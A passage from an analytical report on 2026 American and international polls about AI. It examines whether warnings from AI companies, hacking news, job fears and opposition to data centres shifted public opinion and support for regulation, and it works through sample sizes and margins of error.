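| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited | Roser |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive | The Straits Times |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | Slowing AI development | 55% good, 13% bad | The Straits Times |
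| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow | Labow |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good | ABC News |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 6–9 November | 1,705 | Party with the better approach to regulating AI | 28% Democrats, 20% Republicans | The Straits Times |

CBS News and YouGov also polled 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, days after Amodei's essay. CBS News reported that most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that a larger share were worried that people would use the models to harm others.

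The polls in the table are not directly comparable, so they don't establish a trend. The share with a negative view of AI's effect on society was 39% in September and 57% in October, but half of the September respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while almost everyone answered the October question. If no one changed their mind in between, about 18 points of the undecided half went to "bad" and 31 to "good" when pressed. On that assumption, people without a ready opinion lean towards calling AI good for society, even though the higher negative share in October makes the public look gloomier.

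### The rise from 36% to 39%

Only one pair of results comes from the same pollster asking the same question just before and just after the September warnings. The share of respondents who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. The rise could easily be due to chance, though it looks like a small effect of the warnings.

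The size of the August sample matters here, but The Straits Times does not say which poll the 36% came from. Ipsos ran at least two national polls for Reuters late that month. The one of 21–24 August had 1,215 respondents, according to Ipsos' published questionnaire and results (2026). Ipsos' *Cost of living remains top of mind for voters* (2026) covers another, of 28–31 August.

With 1,215 people in August and 1,277 in September, the standard error of the change is √(0.36 × 0.64/1,215 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277), or about 1.9 percentage points. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a change must be at least 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3.8 points. The pollsters' published margins of error (2.9 points in August and 3 in September) are slightly wider than those for a purely random sample, and using them raises the threshold to about 4 points. Choosing a different August poll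 would make little difference, because the threshold stays between 3.5 and 4 points for any August sample of 1,000 to 1,700 people.

If opinion had not changed, two polls of this size would differ by three points or more about one time in eight. Rounding adds more doubt, because the gap between the samples, reported as 36% and 39%, could be anywhere from two to four points.

September's reading was the highest since March, but that also adds little evidence of a change. If Ipsos asked the question every month, September's was the seventh reading, and it had a one-in-seven chance of being the highest even if opinion had not changed.

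The polls were also too small to show that the warnings failed. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven, and a seven-point rise would be larger than the effect of the 400-word article on AI risks described earlier. Ipsos would have needed about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of three points.

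Questioning the same people twice would have required fewer respondents to detect the same change. Someone who disliked AI in August probably still disliked it in September, so comparing each person with their earlier self cancels out much of the random variation. If individual answers in the two months had a correlation of 0.7, the threshold for statistical significance with 1,250 people would fall from about 3.8 points to 2.1, and a three-point rise would be significant.

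The national average also dilutes any effect, since 69% of respondents said they had followed news of the companies' call for a slowdown. If only those people reacted, a three-point rise overall would require a rise of more than four points among them. Comparing their September answers with those of the other 31% would not isolate the effect, because people who follow AI news probably differed from the rest before the warnings.

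The Hugging Face attack was already public by the time of the August baseline, so the 36% probably includes any alarm about it. The comparison can at best capture the effect of September's events.

### Extinction and loss of control

Fear that AI threatens humanity was common well before 2026. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately could not control. In mid-September 2026, after the warnings, a Politico poll found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

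Those figures show no sign of a surge in three years, though the questions differ too much to rule out a moderate change. Interia's summary describes the 63% as people who see a serious threat, but that total includes 26% who chose "moderate" risk. About 37% gave a stronger answer, with roughly 20% seeing a significant risk and 17% thinking the destruction of humanity almost certain.

Other pollsters that autumn got very different results with different wording. Quinnipiac University asked in September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. The phrase "could potentially" makes it easy to express concern, since people can be concerned about something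 they think unlikely, while calling a risk "high" requires judging how likely it is.

Within about six weeks, polls put the share of Americans who feared for humanity at 33%, 37%, 63% and 73%. Any rise the warnings caused would have to be very large to stand out against these differences.

The same problem affects opinion on the pace of AI. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told the Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September, AP-NORC's figure was 64%. The seven-point gap is more likely to come from the pollsters' different samples and questions than from Americans becoming less worried during four months of hacking, resignations and warnings. YouGov polls people who have signed up to its panel, whereas NORC recruits its panel at random.

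Roser leaves out surveys of self-recruited panels because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% did. That case is extreme and probably has little bearing on a question about the pace of AI, but it is a reason not to combine the two kinds of poll in one trend.

Pew's trend is longer and more reliable than most, although Pew described AI slightly differently in 2021. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to The Indian Express (2026). Among adults under 30, it rose from 39% to 55% in two years. These increases came before the September warnings, so part of any further rise in Pew's next poll may be the earlier trend continuing.

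### Support for a slowdown and for rules

In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, about four times as many people said slowing AI down would be good as said it would be bad. Most respondents also wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. When asked to choose, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite.

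Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters favoured a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, 19 points more than in Monmouth University's January 2023 poll. This difference is weak evidence that the warnings raised support, because the polls were more than three and a half years apart and Monmouth's question did not include the appealing word "bipartisan". Other pairs of polls show the opposite change. For example, respondents to the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll favoured slowing AI down by a wider margin than those polled in September 2026.

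Support for strict control was already high before the warnings. In August 2025, 68% of Americans said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety, and 61% said it should to ensure economic stability. Most people favoured rules in both years, but the effect of the warnings is unknown because none of the autumn polls repeated the 2025 questions.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. About as many said this of protecting American workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. These differences are more informative than any single share, because respondents can easily call any goal important.

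People who want the government to act on AI have little faith in the politicians who would do it. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said that neither could do a good job. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped. Someone who trusts neither party on AI can support a safety law in a poll and still have no reason to vote for either party because of it.

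One respondent, Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that progress speeds up by itself once it gets going. "So the speed doesn't really bother me," she said, according to the Los Angeles Times. She already expected the rapid progress that campaigners forecast. She worried instead that people would use AI too much, become lazy and lose personal connections, none of which depends on when AGI arrives.

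### What else could have changed people's minds

The hacking incidents are the hardest rival explanation to separate from the warnings. In October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. The Hugging Face attack may have taught people that AI is already dangerous, regardless of when they expect AGI. Or it may have taught them that AI is more advanced than they had thought, which made AGI seem nearer. The published results don't show which of these happened.

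Fear of job losses also predated the autumn warnings. In June, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026). That month, 71% told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. The CBS News survey found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways, and that people who want the government to restrict AI are especially worried about jobs. Fear for one's job may therefore explain some of the support for regulation that campaigners would like to attribute to fear of superintelligence.

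Data centres gave people a local reason to dislike the industry, because they use a lot of electricity and water and make noise. Plans for new ones became an issue in many towns during 2026. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes a poll, published in the same week as Trump's "hoax" posts, which found that Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the past year. Someone who has just heard about a data centre next door may tell a pollster that AI is bad for society without thinking about AGI.

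Voters' general mood had also worsened. In the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, the share who thought the country was on the wrong track rose four points between August and September, to 56%, while the share with a negative view of AI's impact rose three points. Petrol prices were climbing because of the war with Iran. Irritated people may rate almost anything worse than they did a month earlier, and a pollster could check this by asking about an unrelated technology at the same time.

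Party loyalty may have pushed opinion in opposite directions, with the warnings alarming Democrats and Trump's posts reassuring Republicans, which would leave the average almost unchanged. The parties had begun to separate before he posted. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. But the Reuters/Ipsos polls are too small to measure small shifts within one party. The poll of 21–24 August included 324 Republicans, for whom Ipsos gives a margin of error of 5.6 points. With two samples of that size, a change in Republican opinion would have to be about eight points or more to be reliably distinguished from chance.

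Judgements of the president's AI policy are an equally poor guide to what people think of the warnings. In late September, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. In November, 26% of registered voters approved and 56% disapproved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both figures were lower in November because more respondents had no opinion. Among those with an opinion, approval was about 32% in both polls. Trump's overall approval rating in the November Reuters/Ipsos poll was also 32%, so many respondents were probably rating the president rather than his AI policy.

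Above all, none of the reported survey results includes a question about when people expect AGI. The pollsters asked about danger, pace, jobs, trust and regulation. The question about pace comes closest, but someone can think AI is moving too fast because schools cannot keep up with chatbots, without expecting AGI soon. The results therefore cannot show whether the warnings made anyone expect AGI sooner, or whether that expectation changed their view of regulation.

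The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a better baseline. It reports two surveys with the same core questions, one of 1,330 adults in February and March and one of 1,320 in June and July. Both came before the warnings and would help researchers estimate where opinion was already heading, so a third survey with the same questions would be more useful than another one-off poll. It would still need to ask when people expect AGI to arrive, and even then it could only show that expectations and support for regulation had changed together.

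### AI in the midterm elections

The midterms were the first large test of whether the warnings had made AI regulation a priority for voters. The results differ between AI and data centres.

In a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, 1% of voters said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. Mills (2026) reports this in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, drawing on a panel discussion with Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan. But when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

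CBS News reported a much higher figure for the narrower subject of AI data centres. More than half of voters in its exit polls said the centres were a major factor in their vote, though other issues mattered more, according to *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The two results are compatible because a voter can call several things major factors but name only one that drove the vote. A single-answer question therefore misses any issue that comes second or third on many people's lists.

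Living costs were Americans' main concern before and after the midterm elections. Inflation was the top personal concern in the September Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, at 45%. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that AP-NORC found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI as concerns. In the week after the election, nine in ten respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that Congress should focus on the cost of living in its first 100 days. Smaller shares wanted it to focus on AI regulation, immigration reform or climate change.

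Some polls could not have shown a rise in AI's importance. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 21–24 August, respondents chose the country's most important problem from a list with 14 named subjects, ranging from the economy (22%) to public health (1%). AI was not on the list, so a person worried about superintelligence would have had to choose "other", as 7% did for all sorts of reasons.

Data centres had a clearer effect at the polls. Voters in 41 places decided local ballot measures on data centres or related facilities, and opponents of development won in 40. The measures included a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a construction ban in Ohio. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) also reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all campaigned against data centres.

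Fear of powerful AI was probably a minor reason for this. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. In their own words, opponents most often cited environmental damage (28% of answers), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and higher utility bills (10%). One distrustful respondent wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what advocates of safety testing ask for. But the 13% covers every kind of distrust, including dislike of the companies.

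The researchers also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. They suggest the issue helped the Democrats win. It may have, but the survey was taken before the September warnings and cannot show whether people's opinion on data centres or their choice of party came first. People who had already turned against Trump could have adopted his opponents' position on data centres along with the rest of their platform.

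Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas, Michigan and several congressional races, told Newsweek's panel that he heard a vaguer complaint from voters, who felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". This is one adviser's impression, but it suggests people may react to a general sense of speed without any particular forecast in mind. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought the executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had added to anxieties that began with distrust of social media companies.

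### Polls outside the United States

A comparison with other countries could remove some of these confounders. Britons and Canadians heard the same warnings and the same news about Hugging Face, but they had no midterms, and Trump's posts did not come from their own party leader. If worry about AI rose about as much there as in the United States, American politics could not be the main cause. If it rose only in the United States, the warnings would be a weaker explanation.

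The largest international survey of 2026 was published in June, too early to measure any effect of the autumn warnings. In its fifth annual AI Monitor, which covers 32 countries, Ipsos (2026) concluded that opinions were changing more slowly than the technology. It found that attitudes had shifted suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and little since. Forecasts of AGI became much more prominent in those later years, which weakly suggests that a product people could try changed more minds than predictions did.

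People under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and also the most likely to be excited about it (56%). A sense that AI will matter soon seems to raise both hope and fear, as with the Swedes who expected both the benefits and the harms early. Ipsos' summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 66% of people in the 32 countries expected AI to affect their daily lives more over the next three to five years than it had before, while 54% said that products using it had already profoundly changed their lives. Of these international results, the 66% figure comes closest to measuring whether people think AGI is near, but people could also expect a greater effect from ordinary improvements, such as a better phone assistant.
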